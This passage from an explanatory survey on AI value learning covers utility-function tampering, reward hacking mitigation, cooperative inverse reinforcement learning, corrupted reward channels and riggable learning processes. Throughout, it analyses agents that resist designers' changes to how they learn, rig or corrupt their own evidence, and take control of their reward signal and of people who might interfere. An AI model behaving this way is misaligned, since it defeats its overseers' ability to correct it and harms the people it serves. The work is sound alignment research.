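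Their Claim 1 is that a standard reward maximizer may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its utility function. One exception is when the function already gives every state the maximum value. Claim 2 is that, under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its utility function is to preserve it. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function if the function is private and state-based. Claim 3 does not require the function to be uninformative, because the agent plans as though its future selves would never observe the later functions.

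A designer may end up with one kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of the learning algorithm SARSA are naturally TI-considering. SARSA updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning, which uses the best action available next, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

### Screening new experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the same principle to agents that learn by trial and error. Their method treats each new experience (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) as a proposed change to the agent. It trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without, then scores the behaviour of both with the agent's present estimates of reward and future value,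 which it holds fixed. The agent learns from the experience only if including it does not lower the score. To save time, the method usually runs this comparison only when a reward differs noticeably from the agent's prediction.

If the agent's estimates are within $\epsilon$ of true performance, the method rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\epsilon$ and accepts every experience that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. The bound is $2\epsilon$ because the scores of the two copies may be wrong in opposite directions.

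The tests covered four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In one gridworld, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary learners exploited flaws like this one, while agents using the method performed about as well as agents that learned from the true reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The method has to evaluate an experience before the agent learns from it. When Opryshko and colleagues instead compared the agent before and after a single training step, they could not reliably prevent exploitation. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its estimates already favoured the new behaviour.

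Much of the protection comes from the agent's early training, which has to be free of exploits. In one gridworld, an agent without such training did no better than an ordinary learner. An agent with no screening, whose reward estimates were frozen after early training, matched the ideal agent in five of the seven tasks but failed badly where those estimates contained errors.

Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a bad start can entrench bad preferences. The naive Cake or Death problem works the same way. In the grid with the user, an agent that had learned to value rocks would give a low score to a future spent gathering diamonds, so it would probably reject the experience that could correct it.

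### One utility function for all the candidates

The cake agent became willing to learn when it scored plans with its later values, but the hedonistic chess agent also used its later values and gave itself a trivial goal. They behaved differently because the chess agent's later utility function is whatever its program contains at that point, while the cake agent's later weights come from a learning process that its designer specified in advance. Under a sensible learning process, overwriting the program is not evidence that the new function is correct.

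This difference is easier to see in the composite utility function that makes a value-learning agent an observation-utility maximizer:

$$\tilde U(h) = \sum_U U(h)\,P_2(U \mid h)$$

For the cake agent, $\tilde U$ counts cakes in any history where the answer was "cake" and deaths in any history where it was "death". If there was no answer, it averages the two counts. The agent learns from the answer which kind of history it is in, but $\tilde U$ scores that history the same way before and after the answer. The agent's present and future selves therefore agree about what it should do after each answer.

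The agent has no reason to protect either candidate utility function. Suppose the answer is "cake", so the weight of $u_d$ falls from 0.5 to 0. An agent that kept $u_d$ and caused three deaths would score 0 by $\tilde U$, while one that baked the cake would score 1.

This is true only if the agent really maximizes $\tilde U$. A programmer might instead store the current weights, have the agent plan with the resulting mix, and update the weights separately as evidence arrives. That agent maximizes a function it will later replace, so it has the naive Cake or Death problem again. Everitt and colleagues recommend that an agent maximize the predicted output of its current learning process. This extends current-reward-function optimization from the utility function to the process that produces it.

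However, the learning process $P_2$ is part of $\tilde U$, so the agent has the same reason to protect it that a realistic agent has to protect its utility function. Suppose the designers decide, before the cake agent has asked, that death should never have been a candidate. They want to install a new learning process that favours cake whatever the answer. With the new process, the agent would bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 by the old $\tilde U$. If it keeps the old process and asks, it expects 2. It would therefore give up as much as 1.5 to stop the designers, three times what the naive agent would give up to avoid an answer. A value-learning agent can thus welcome every answer and still resist changes to how it learns from them, unless its designers also make it ignore such changes when it plans, as a TI-ignoring agent does.

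How strongly the agent resists depends on what $P_2$ counts as evidence. The designers' decision can itself appear in the agent's history. If $P_2$ treated the decision as conclusive evidence for $u_c$, three deaths would score 0 once the agent knew of it, and the agent would gain nothing by keeping the old process. But $P_2$ could instead give all the weight to whichever utility function the agent's program currently contains. The chess agent's command would then count as evidence for the function that always returns 1, and a value-learning agent with this $P_2$ would have the same reason as a hedonistic agent to send the command.

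## Deciding what counts as evidence about the right utility function

Dewey left the designer to write $P_2(U \mid h)$, the probability of each candidate utility function given the history. One way to do so is with Bayes' rule. If $d$ is everything the principal has said, chosen or rewarded in the history $h$, and $a$ is everything the agent has done, then

$$P_2(U \mid h) = \frac{P(U)\,P(d \mid U, a)}{\sum_{U'} P(U')\,P(d \mid U', a)}$$

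The designer has to supply a set of candidate utility functions, a prior probability $P(U)$ for each, and a likelihood $P(d \mid U, a)$, which is how probable the principal's words and choices $d$ would be if $U$ were the right function.

The agent can never learn a utility function that is missing from its pool of candidates, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between candidates that already have some. If the sandwich drone's only candidates are $U_{home}$ and $U_{work}$ and the customer is at the gym, no reply can send the drone there. A lopsided prior does less harm, since enough good evidence can outweigh it. A wrong likelihood can be worse than either, because each new piece of evidence can then push the agent further from the truth.

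### How a wrong likelihood produces confident error

Suppose customers now reply through a form on which "home" is already ticked. Customers at home always send "home", while customers at the office overlook the tick and send "home" three times in four. The drone's designer doesn't know about the form and still assumes that nine replies in ten are correct. The drone starts with a probability of 0.5 for each function.

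| Replies received | Drone's probability for $U_{home}$ | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| One "home" | 90% | 57% |
| Three "home" | 99.9% | 70% |
| Three "home" and one "work" | 98.8% | 0% |

The drone's likelihood multiplies the odds of $U_{home}$ by nine for every "home" reply and divides them by nine for every "work" reply. A customer at the office sends about three "home" replies for every "work", so four typical replies multiply the odds by 81. The drone therefore becomes more confident in the wrong address as it questions this customer further. With the correct likelihood, a single "work" would rule out $U_{home}$, because customers at home never send that reply.

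The error also discourages the drone from asking again. After one "home" it is 90% sure, so even a perfect answer could add only 0.1 to its expected utility, the same amount that sending a message subtracts. A drone with the correct likelihood would be 57% sure and would send a second message, which would raise its expected utility slightly, from 0.571 to 0.579.

The designer could find this mistake by checking where past customers really were, but there is no such check for a utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended utility function or the utilities it assigns. The agent therefore has nothing to compare the principal's words with, and it cannot learn the likelihood from data inside its model. Learning from complaints would not help by itself, because the agent would need another likelihood to tell whether a complaint means that the customer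 wanted something different or that this customer complains about everything.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix values

An agent cannot learn both what people want and how they go wrong just by watching them, even if it can already predict what they would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour by pairing a utility function $R$ with a "planner" $p$, which turns any utility function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every utility function belongs to some pair that fits, because the planner can ignore $R$ and always output $\pi$.

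A customer who always orders tuna sandwiches and never egg may prefer tuna and choose accordingly. But someone who prefers egg and reliably picks the worse option would place the same orders, as would someone who has no preference and orders out of habit. An agent that believed the customer preferred egg would bring egg sandwiches and expect the customer to be better off.

Scientists usually deal with such rivals by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair, and find that it favours the wrong ones. Three absurd pairs need hardly more than a description of the behaviour itself:

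- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a utility function that is zero everywhere;
- a planner that greedily takes the best immediate action, with a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else;
- a planner that takes the worst immediate action, with the negative of that utility function.

The second pair uses Dewey's trick for fitting every agent into the observation-utility form. Any pair that fits must be nearly as long as these, since running its planner on its utility function reproduces $\pi$. A realistic account of a person's values and biases is longer still. Reversing both its planner and its utility function gives a pair of about the same length that also reproduces $\pi$, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer a person's values over their exact negation.

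The argument depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest string, but Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons, though not a full proof, to think that no reasonable language works that way. They conclude that a designer needs "normative assumptions" about which actions count as mistakes. People already make such assumptions about one another and often agree, so the task may be feasible, but these shared assumptions have to enter the likelihood from a source other than the observed behaviour.

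### Assuming that people choose well, with some noise

The commonest assumption is that people are noisily rational. A person with utility function $U$ picks option $x$ with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(x \mid U) = \frac{e^{U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{U(x')}}$$

If tuna is worth 1 to a customer and egg 0, the customer orders tuna 73% of the time. Small mistakes are common under this rule and large ones are rare. The rule also assumes that mistakes are random, so they should cancel out over many choices, but real biases recur. Suppose a customer who would prefer egg orders tuna on ten mornings because the menu lists it first. If the rival utility function gives egg 1 and tuna 0, each order multiplies the odds in favour of tuna by $e$, or about 2.7, and after ten orders they are 22,000 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier experiments in which repeated poor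 choices distorted the inference in this way.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed a different part of the likelihood. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a utility function from a person's behaviour by assuming that the person acts optimally, or nearly so. A simple version would give the robot whatever utility function it infers, so a robot watching someone make coffee would adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. The standard method also assumes that the person acts as though nobody were trying to learn from them, but making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone where the spare beans are.

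They replaced this with a game between a human and a robot. The game begins in a random state of the world, with a random parameter $\theta$ that determines the utility function and never changes. Both players know the prior probabilities, but only the human sees $\theta$. In each round the two act, see each other's actions, and receive the same utility, calculated with the true $\theta$. The robot's goal is therefore always to serve the human's utility function, and it only has to learn what that function is. Both players gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, although nobody has programmed teaching or learning as a goal.

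In one of their examples, the players make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that the human prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the human values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.04, the human raises the total from 47.84 to 51.

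The best action for someone working alone can be the wrong one when a robot is watching to learn, even if the robot assumes it is watching an expert at work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to violate this assumption. An agent built on the assumption may then misread people who are trying to help it.

Their solution describes the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw $\theta$. Real people and robots don't coordinate this way in advance, and finding the solution takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces that computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. The method also doesn't require the human to be rational, so the designer can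 use more realistic models of people, but still has to choose one.

### Outcomes that the evidence never covers

People have far more preferences than their behavior reveals. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, a preference he has never had to act on. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, shares this preference, because he can infer it from things almost everyone values, such as health. He proposes that machines infer preferences the same way.

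In his main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An agent that concludes she simply likes being vaccinated has learned nothing about how she feels about flu. If it also models her beliefs, it can work out that she values the vaccination because she expects it to reduce her risk of flu. Suppose she assigns having flu a utility of −10 and thinks the vaccination lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her, and the agent can predict how she would feel about other ways of avoiding flu.

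This helps with situations no one has faced before, since most catastrophes would destroy things people are known to value. But the method depends on people pursuing their deeper values sensibly, which behaviour cannot confirm. It also requires a good model of what people believe. A shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an agent should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

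A designer could avoid interpreting behaviour by giving the agent examples of rated outcomes. Soares (2015) examines this approach in *The Value Learning Problem*. Its chief weakness is that the examples may support several rules equally well. He retells a story from machine learning about a program trained to recognize tanks hidden in woods. It did very well on photographs held back from training and badly on new ones. The original photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, so the program had learned to recognize the weather.

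A set of examples that gives happy people high ratings and suffering people low ones has the same fault. It fits the rule "happy people are good", but it also fits "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are good", and an agent that learned the second rule might fill the world with easily made smiling dolls. Nobody would think to include such a doll among the low-rated examples. In Bayesian terms, both rules give the examples the same likelihood, so the examples don't change the prior odds between the rules.

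Soares therefore wants an agent that notices which features its examples leave undecided and asks about them. But such an agent might ask about unimportant features first. He imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and asks whether the people need brains only after its programmers have lost interest. To ask the important questions first, it would already need to know roughly what people care about.

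Even a well-chosen label can lose its meaning as the agent's understanding changes. Programmers might train an agent to make diamond by labelling carbon atoms in its model of the world. If the agent then adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon atoms in it and become indifferent between all outcomes it considers likely. Hibbard's agent had the same problem of matching a description to its model, but here a match that once worked can stop working.

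People's preferences can also depend on what they have been able to see. Soares describes an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend and spend what it saves on the operator. Either way, it can report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the outcome in which the friend was abandoned. If the agent's likelihood treats this approval as a judgement on what really happened, the agent would learn to abandon the friend.

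### An agent that only wants better evidence

Everitt and colleagues call a design direct learning when the agent maximizes the intended utility function itself and treats whatever the user provides as evidence about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an example. Such an agent cannot rewrite its goal, because the goal is a fact about the user, not part of the agent's code. The agent can still affect the evidence, so Everitt and colleagues ask what reason it would have to do that, and adapt their three assumptions about the utility function to the user's data.

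1. **The data are private to the agent.** This fails if the customer's reply to the drone also unlocks the front door.
2. **The intended function does not otherwise affect what happens in the world**, so the data carry no news about anything else. This fails if customers who prefer office deliveries also tend to lock their gates at home.
3. **Utility does not depend on the data.** The drone must earn nothing for the reply itself.

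Under these assumptions, the data can affect utility only through the agent's later choices, like the reply in the drone's diagram. It follows that the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended utility function (Claim 4). In the grid with the rocks and the diamond, a direct learning agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can, then gathers diamonds. The TI-ignoring agent accepted correction only if the user happened to be on its route.

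Wanting better information can lead an agent to harm people. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Suppose telephoning the customer every few minutes would raise the accuracy of the drone's information from 90% to 99%. Neither $U_{home}$ nor $U_{work}$ includes a penalty for annoying the customer, so the calls are worth 0.09 under both. The drone will stop pestering people only if its candidate utility functions place value on leaving them alone.

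Claim 4 also concerns what the agent wants, not whether it learns the truth. If the agent's likelihood treats a sincere correction as noise, the agent will ignore the correction. A likelihood that assumes a noisily rational user does not model data the agent has damaged, because a corrupted message may not resemble anything a rational user would send.

### When the evidence is corrupt

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) imagine a city whose AI learns residents' preferences through a web page. While trying out improvements to the page, the AI finds that it can submit preferences itself. It submits approval of its own actions, including these submissions, and the residents' views gradually disappear from the data. In a subtler case, a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils phrases its question so that its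 supervisor will almost certainly answer "paperclips", whatever they want. A good likelihood function would therefore give that answer almost no weight.

An agent that learns only from a reward signal has no way to make such allowances. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one, and showed how little such an agent can guarantee if the corruption may take any form. Armstrong and Mindermann restate the result in terms of regret, the amount by which a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy for the true utility function $R$:

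$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\,R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever the agent does, there is some utility function it cannot rule out under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two sealed parcels, each with a true value between −1 and 1 and a label that may be false in any way. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the agent takes a parcel worth −1 and leaves one worth 1. An agent that always takes the left parcel can have this regret. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret can still be 1, and no other method of choosing guarantees less.

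The agent could escape this result if it knew something about how the corruption worked, but it has little chance of learning that from a bare number, because "this state is good" and "this state is bad but the signal is broken" can predict exactly the same rewards. If the agent accidentally breaks the signal and receives a high reward, it concludes that breaking the signal was a good idea, so the corruption can persist.

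The remedy is feedback about states other than the current one, which Everitt and Hutter call decoupled data. Suppose the drone visits four customers, one of whom has a faulty terminal that reports full marks for every visit to that address. If each terminal rates only its own address, no other report contradicts the false one. If each terminal rates all four addresses, three accurate reports contradict it. When the designer knows that at most one terminal is faulty, three reports on each address are enough, because at least two must be accurate and agree. Everitt and Hutter report a theorem from the 2017 work that an agent can infer the true utility function from sufficiently rich decoupled data, even though some of the data are corrupt.

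Different sources of feedback give evidence about the value of different states. A person's action is evidence about the states they expect it to lead to, and a comparison between two past events is evidence about those events. Stories can describe any situation, including ones nobody should try out, so an agent could learn from them that disabling its own cameras is bad without ever doing it.

The guarantee requires the designer to know something about how widespread the corruption can be. If three of the four terminals are faulty in the same way, comparing them confirms the error. Everitt and Hutter report that the 2017 paper contains an environment in which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fails to prevent corruption, and they say that how rich the data must be is an open question. They also warn that if a learner penalizes corrupt data at first but adjusts to it over time, an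 agent that plans far enough ahead may accept the penalty and keep supplying corrupt data.

### The signal and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the problem persists even when all feedback so far has been honest. Suppose a customer rates each delivery and the drone's computer stores the rating. The hypothesis that the drone should satisfy customers and the hypothesis that it should make the stored number high fit every honest rating equally well. A capable agent could test them by altering the number once and seeing whether its reward matches the altered number or the customer's actual rating. The reward would match the altered number, so the agent would then take control of the number and of anyone who might interfere.

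The argument needs several assumptions:

- the agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does;
- it weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally;
- it has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis;
- testing the two hypotheses is cheap by the standards of both;
- an agent with enough ways to act can probably bring about anything we have no theoretical reason to think impossible;
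- it can outplay people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Cohen and colleagues accept that these assumptions are open to dispute. A designer can do the most about the one concerning bias. A direct learning agent's candidate utility functions score the state of the world, not the stored rating, so they don't include the second hypothesis about its goal. This only helps if the designer can write such candidates and a likelihood function that distinguishes doctored ratings from real ones. Agents that plan only a short way ahead, or that imitate people instead of maximizing, may also gain little from the test. Like Dewey's, the argument applies only to agents that choose their actions to maximize reward, and training with rewards may not produce such agents.

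With decoupled data, an agent can compare terminals and find one that disagrees with the rest. But the hypothesis that the agent should make the stored ratings high fits the honest ratings from every terminal, so no amount of accurate feedback counts against that hypothesis unless the agent has some other reason to believe that people value what the ratings describe.

### Evaluators who cannot see everything

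*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training an AI to report its beliefs honestly. Its example is a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The system's developers also want to know whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured that, so they can judge answers about sunshine only by what the other measurements suggest.

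An honest system that reports its own best guess about the sunshine could do as well in training as one that predicts what the evaluators would accept as true. The two give the same answers as long as the evaluators are right in every training case. Their answers differ later, for instance when an instrument jams and misleads the evaluators but not the systems. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

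The theorem does not show that the dishonest system is likely. It covers only methods that treat all systems that perform optimally under every change in conditions as equally good, so it would not apply to a method that favoured honest systems for some other reason, such as how they work internally. The equivalent for a value learner is a prior that favours what the principal wants over what the principal would approve on the evidence available. If the two have always coincided, that prior determines which one the agent pursues once they differ.

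## Testing whether the agent can steer what it learns

A value-learning agent can sometimes steer what it learns, although Dewey claimed in *Learning What to Value* that it cannot purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function as long as its probabilities obey the axioms of probability. The sandwich drone example seemed to support his claim, because the expected weight of $U_{home}$ was 0.5 both before and after the customer's reply. But a small change to the example lets the drone steer its weights without breaking any axiom.

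Suppose the drone can choose between two ways of asking. It can send a plain message, which customers answer correctly nine times in ten, or it can send the form on which "home" is already ticked. As before, customers at home always return the form marked "home", and customers at the office do so three times in four. The drone has seen enough replies to know that seven forms in eight come back marked "home". Its learning process, $P_2$, still treats every reply as 90% reliable, however the drone obtained it. After using the form, the expected weight of $U_{home}$ is

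$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.1 = 0.8$$

After the plain message it is 0.5. Now suppose that flights to homes succeed nine times in ten and flights to offices only six times in ten. The drone scores the form at 0.78 and the plain message at 0.675, so it sends the form. Customers do worse as a result, because after the form the drone flies most office customers' sandwiches to empty houses. Deliveries succeed 52.5% of the time with the form and 67.5% with the plain message.

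The drone's probabilities are consistent throughout. For any policy $\pi$,

$$P(U \mid \pi) = \sum_h P_1(h \mid \pi)\, P_2(U \mid h)$$

The left side is the prior probability of $U$ given that the agent follows $\pi$, and the right side is its expected posterior. The axioms make these equal for any one policy, but $P(U \mid \pi)$ can still differ between policies. Here it is 0.8 for the form and 0.5 for the message.

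Dewey's claim does hold for an agent that uses one model for everything. Suppose the prior $P(U)$ does not depend on the agent's actions $a$, and the agent predicts the principal's data $d$ with the same likelihoods it uses to interpret them. Then the average posterior is

$$\sum_d P(d \mid a)\, \frac{P(U)\,P(d \mid U, a)}{P(d \mid a)} = P(U) \sum_d P(d \mid U, a) = P(U)$$

whatever the agent does. But Dewey's decision rule contains two separate distributions, $P_1$ for predictions and $P_2$ for values, and nothing in the rule ties them together. An agent can improve $P_1$ by watching how people reply, while the likelihood inside $P_2$ stays as the designer wrote it. The better the agent gets at predicting people, the more easily it can exploit the mismatch.

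### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong found the same gap with his cake agent, which can bake one cake or cause three deaths and gives the two utility functions equal weight. This version scores its plans with the weights it will have after its programmers answer, so it avoids the naive Cake or Death problem. But it has worked out from earlier observations that they will say "cake" if it asks.

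If the agent asks, $u_c$ gets all the weight and the agent bakes one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, the weights stay at 0.5 each and it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. It therefore chooses not to ask. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated Cake or Death problem and compares it to plausible deniability. The post *Cake, or death!* attributes the problem to a badly designed learning process, in which the weights change when the agent hears an answer but not when it works out what the answer would be.

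The same fault can make an agent too eager to ask. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 in utility to get someone to say "cake".

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Writing $C(u)$ for "utility function $u$ is correct", he requires that

$$E\big(P(C(u) \mid a)\big) = P(C(u)) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and every action } a$$

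He modelled it on a rule about ordinary beliefs. A Bayesian agent awaiting evidence may expect its probabilities to change, but not in a particular direction. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle similarly requires an agent who knows its future probabilities to adopt them now. Armstrong applies the same requirement to values. The cake agent knows that it would give $u_c$ a weight of 1 after asking, so it must give $u_c$ that weight already. It then places no value on three deaths, and it bakes the cake whether it asks or not.

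An agent that meets the condition can still learn from any answer it cannot predict, as the drone does from a plain message. According to *Cake, or death!*, the condition amounts to requiring that each utility function have a prior that is well defined whatever the agent does. The axioms do not supply such a prior, so the designer has to specify one.

### Statements that mix facts and values

Armstrong then found a case that satisfies the condition and still gives the agent a reason to avoid learning. Suppose the agent can make either three of an easy option or one of a hard option, and will find out whether cake or death is the easy one before it has to act. If it gives equal weight to cake and death being the moral option, it will make three of whichever is easy, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose it expects a reliable source to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. After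 hearing this, it would make one of the hard option, which is worth 1, so it has a reason to avoid hearing the statement. If it expected to hear that the moral option was the easy one, listening would be worth 3, and it would have a strong reason to listen.

Conservation of expected ethics does not rule this out. Cake and death are equally likely to be the hard option, so the statement leaves the expected weight of each utility function at 0.5. It changes only the weights conditional on particular facts. If cake is the easy option, the weight of $u_c$ is 0.5 while the agent stays ignorant and 0 after it has heard the statement and learned which option is easy.

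Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it holds given any fact $f$:

$$E\big(P(C(u) \mid f, a)\big) = P(C(u) \mid f)$$

Let $f$ be "death is easy". The agent knows that if it listens, $u_d$ will have no weight given $f$. The stronger condition then requires $u_d$ to have no weight given $f$ even if the agent doesn't listen. The agent will make one unit of the hard option either way, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

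An agent that meets this condition, and scores its future actions with its future weights, seeks information about its values only to make better decisions. If it could not affect the world, it would not care whether its values changed. Armstrong suggests that a designer may want a more active learner, at least at first. But an agent with an added preference for learning its values may avoid anyone whose contrary opinion would make it less sure of them.

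He did not know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, and he wondered whether it might be too strong. There is good reason to think so if "any fact" includes facts that the agent can bring about. Let $f$ be "a message saying 'cake' arrives from the programmers' account". The message should settle the matter if the agent asked and the programmers replied, but it should leave the weights at 0.5 if the agent broke into the account and sent it. A sound learning process must treat these cases differently, yet the condition requires the same weight given $f$ in both. The condition is reasonable only for facts that the agent's actions do not affect, such as which option is easy.

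### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

A commenter on *Cake, or death!* suggested that the sophisticated problem arises because a "world" in Armstrong's formula describes only what actually happens. If a world instead specified what would happen under every strategy the agent might follow, an agent that knows its programmers would say "cake" would already be in a "cake" world, and it could not leave by not asking them.

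Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, built exact definitions on a similar idea. An environment, $\mu$, gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and $\xi$ is its prior over the possibilities. After a complete history $h$, the learning process leaves the agent with a weighted mix of utility functions:

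$$e(h) = \sum_U P_2(U \mid h)\, U$$

This mix is itself a utility function.

A learning process is **unriggable** for the prior $\xi$ if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the expected mix

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. If two policies give different expected mixes, the process is **riggable**.

A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment alone determines how probable each utility function is, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be some rule $\eta$, giving the probability of each utility function in each environment, such that for every $U$ and $h$

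$$P_2(U \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(U \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Every uninfluenceable learning process is also unriggable. The agent's actions can change how much it learns about its environment, but it cannot expect what it learns to favour one environment over another or, therefore, one utility function over another.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child choosing a career. The child chooses one parent to ask, its mother or its father, and adopts the career that parent names. If the parent says "banker", the child's utility function becomes $U_B$, which is worth 10 because succeeding as a banker is easy. If the parent says "doctor", it becomes $U_D$, which is worth 1. The learning process is the same in every row of the table, and only the child's prior over the parents' answers differs.

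| What the child believes | Probability of $U_B$ if it asks its mother | Probability of $U_B$ if it asks its father | Expected utility (mother, father) | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5, 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5, 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
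| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | 10, 1 | Riggable |

When the parents are sure to agree, there is already a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. But if the child knows that they disagree and what each will say, it learns nothing by asking and chooses its own utility function by choosing which parent to ask.

When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child cannot favour either career by choosing which parent to ask, but no rule $\eta$ fits. If the child asks its mother and she says "banker", two equally likely environments remain, one where the father would also say "banker" and one where he would say "doctor". Since $U_B$ now has a weight of 1, it must have a probability of 1 in both. If the child instead asks its father and he says "doctor", the same reasoning gives $U_D$ a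 probability of 1 in every environment where the father would say "doctor". The rule would then have to assign a probability of 1 to both $U_B$ and $U_D$ in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", which is impossible. In that environment, the child's career depends on which parent it asks.

An auditor cannot classify a learning process by reading its code alone, because the classification also depends on what the agent believes and what it can find out. Suppose the child in the second row can listen at the door before choosing whom to ask. At least one parent favours banking in three of the four combinations, and the child can now go to that parent. It becomes a banker with probability 0.75, and its expected utility rises from 5.5 to 7.75. Being able to listen has made the process riggable. In the first row, listening gains the child nothing.

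### Unriggable processes that the agent can still reverse

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how harmful an unriggable process can be. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. If it plays white, its utility function should be 1 when white wins and 0 otherwise. If it plays black, it should get the opposite function. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two utility functions but not the sides. If it then plays white, its utility function rewards it when white does not win.

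Each utility function still has a probability of one half after the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. Leaving draws aside, an agent that wins half its games against a good opponent expects a utility of 0.5 without the swap and nearly 1 with it. It therefore makes the swap and tries to lose every game.

The statement "the moral option is the hard one" had the same structure. In both cases the average weights stay the same while the link between the weights and some other fact changes. Given that the agent plays white, the swap changes the weight of "white should win" from 1 to 0. Armstrong's stronger condition would rule out the swap, because the agent cannot affect how the coin lands.

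The same thing can happen with people in place of the coin. In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong (2016) lists some things an agent could do if it learned its values by asking humans questions. It could refrain from asking, ask casually or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. If the two answers start out equally likely, all of these actions keep the expected weights the same. In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey pointed out that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same condition under the name "Weak Desire Reflection".

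Armstrong and colleagues show in Theorem 4 that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent, which uses a larger set of environments and a new prior over them. The equivalent makes the same predictions about observations and leaves the agent with the same expected mix after every history. Because the mixes match, replacing the original process with its equivalent doesn't change the agent's best policies.

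For the child with four equally likely combinations, the equivalent rule assigns these utility functions:

| Mother's answer, father's answer | Utility function in this environment |
|---|---|
| Banker, banker | $\tfrac{3}{2}U_B - \tfrac{1}{2}U_D$ |
| Banker, doctor | $\tfrac{1}{2}U_B + \tfrac{1}{2}U_D$ |
| Doctor, banker | $\tfrac{1}{2}U_B + \tfrac{1}{2}U_D$ |
| Doctor, doctor | $\tfrac{3}{2}U_D - \tfrac{1}{2}U_B$ |

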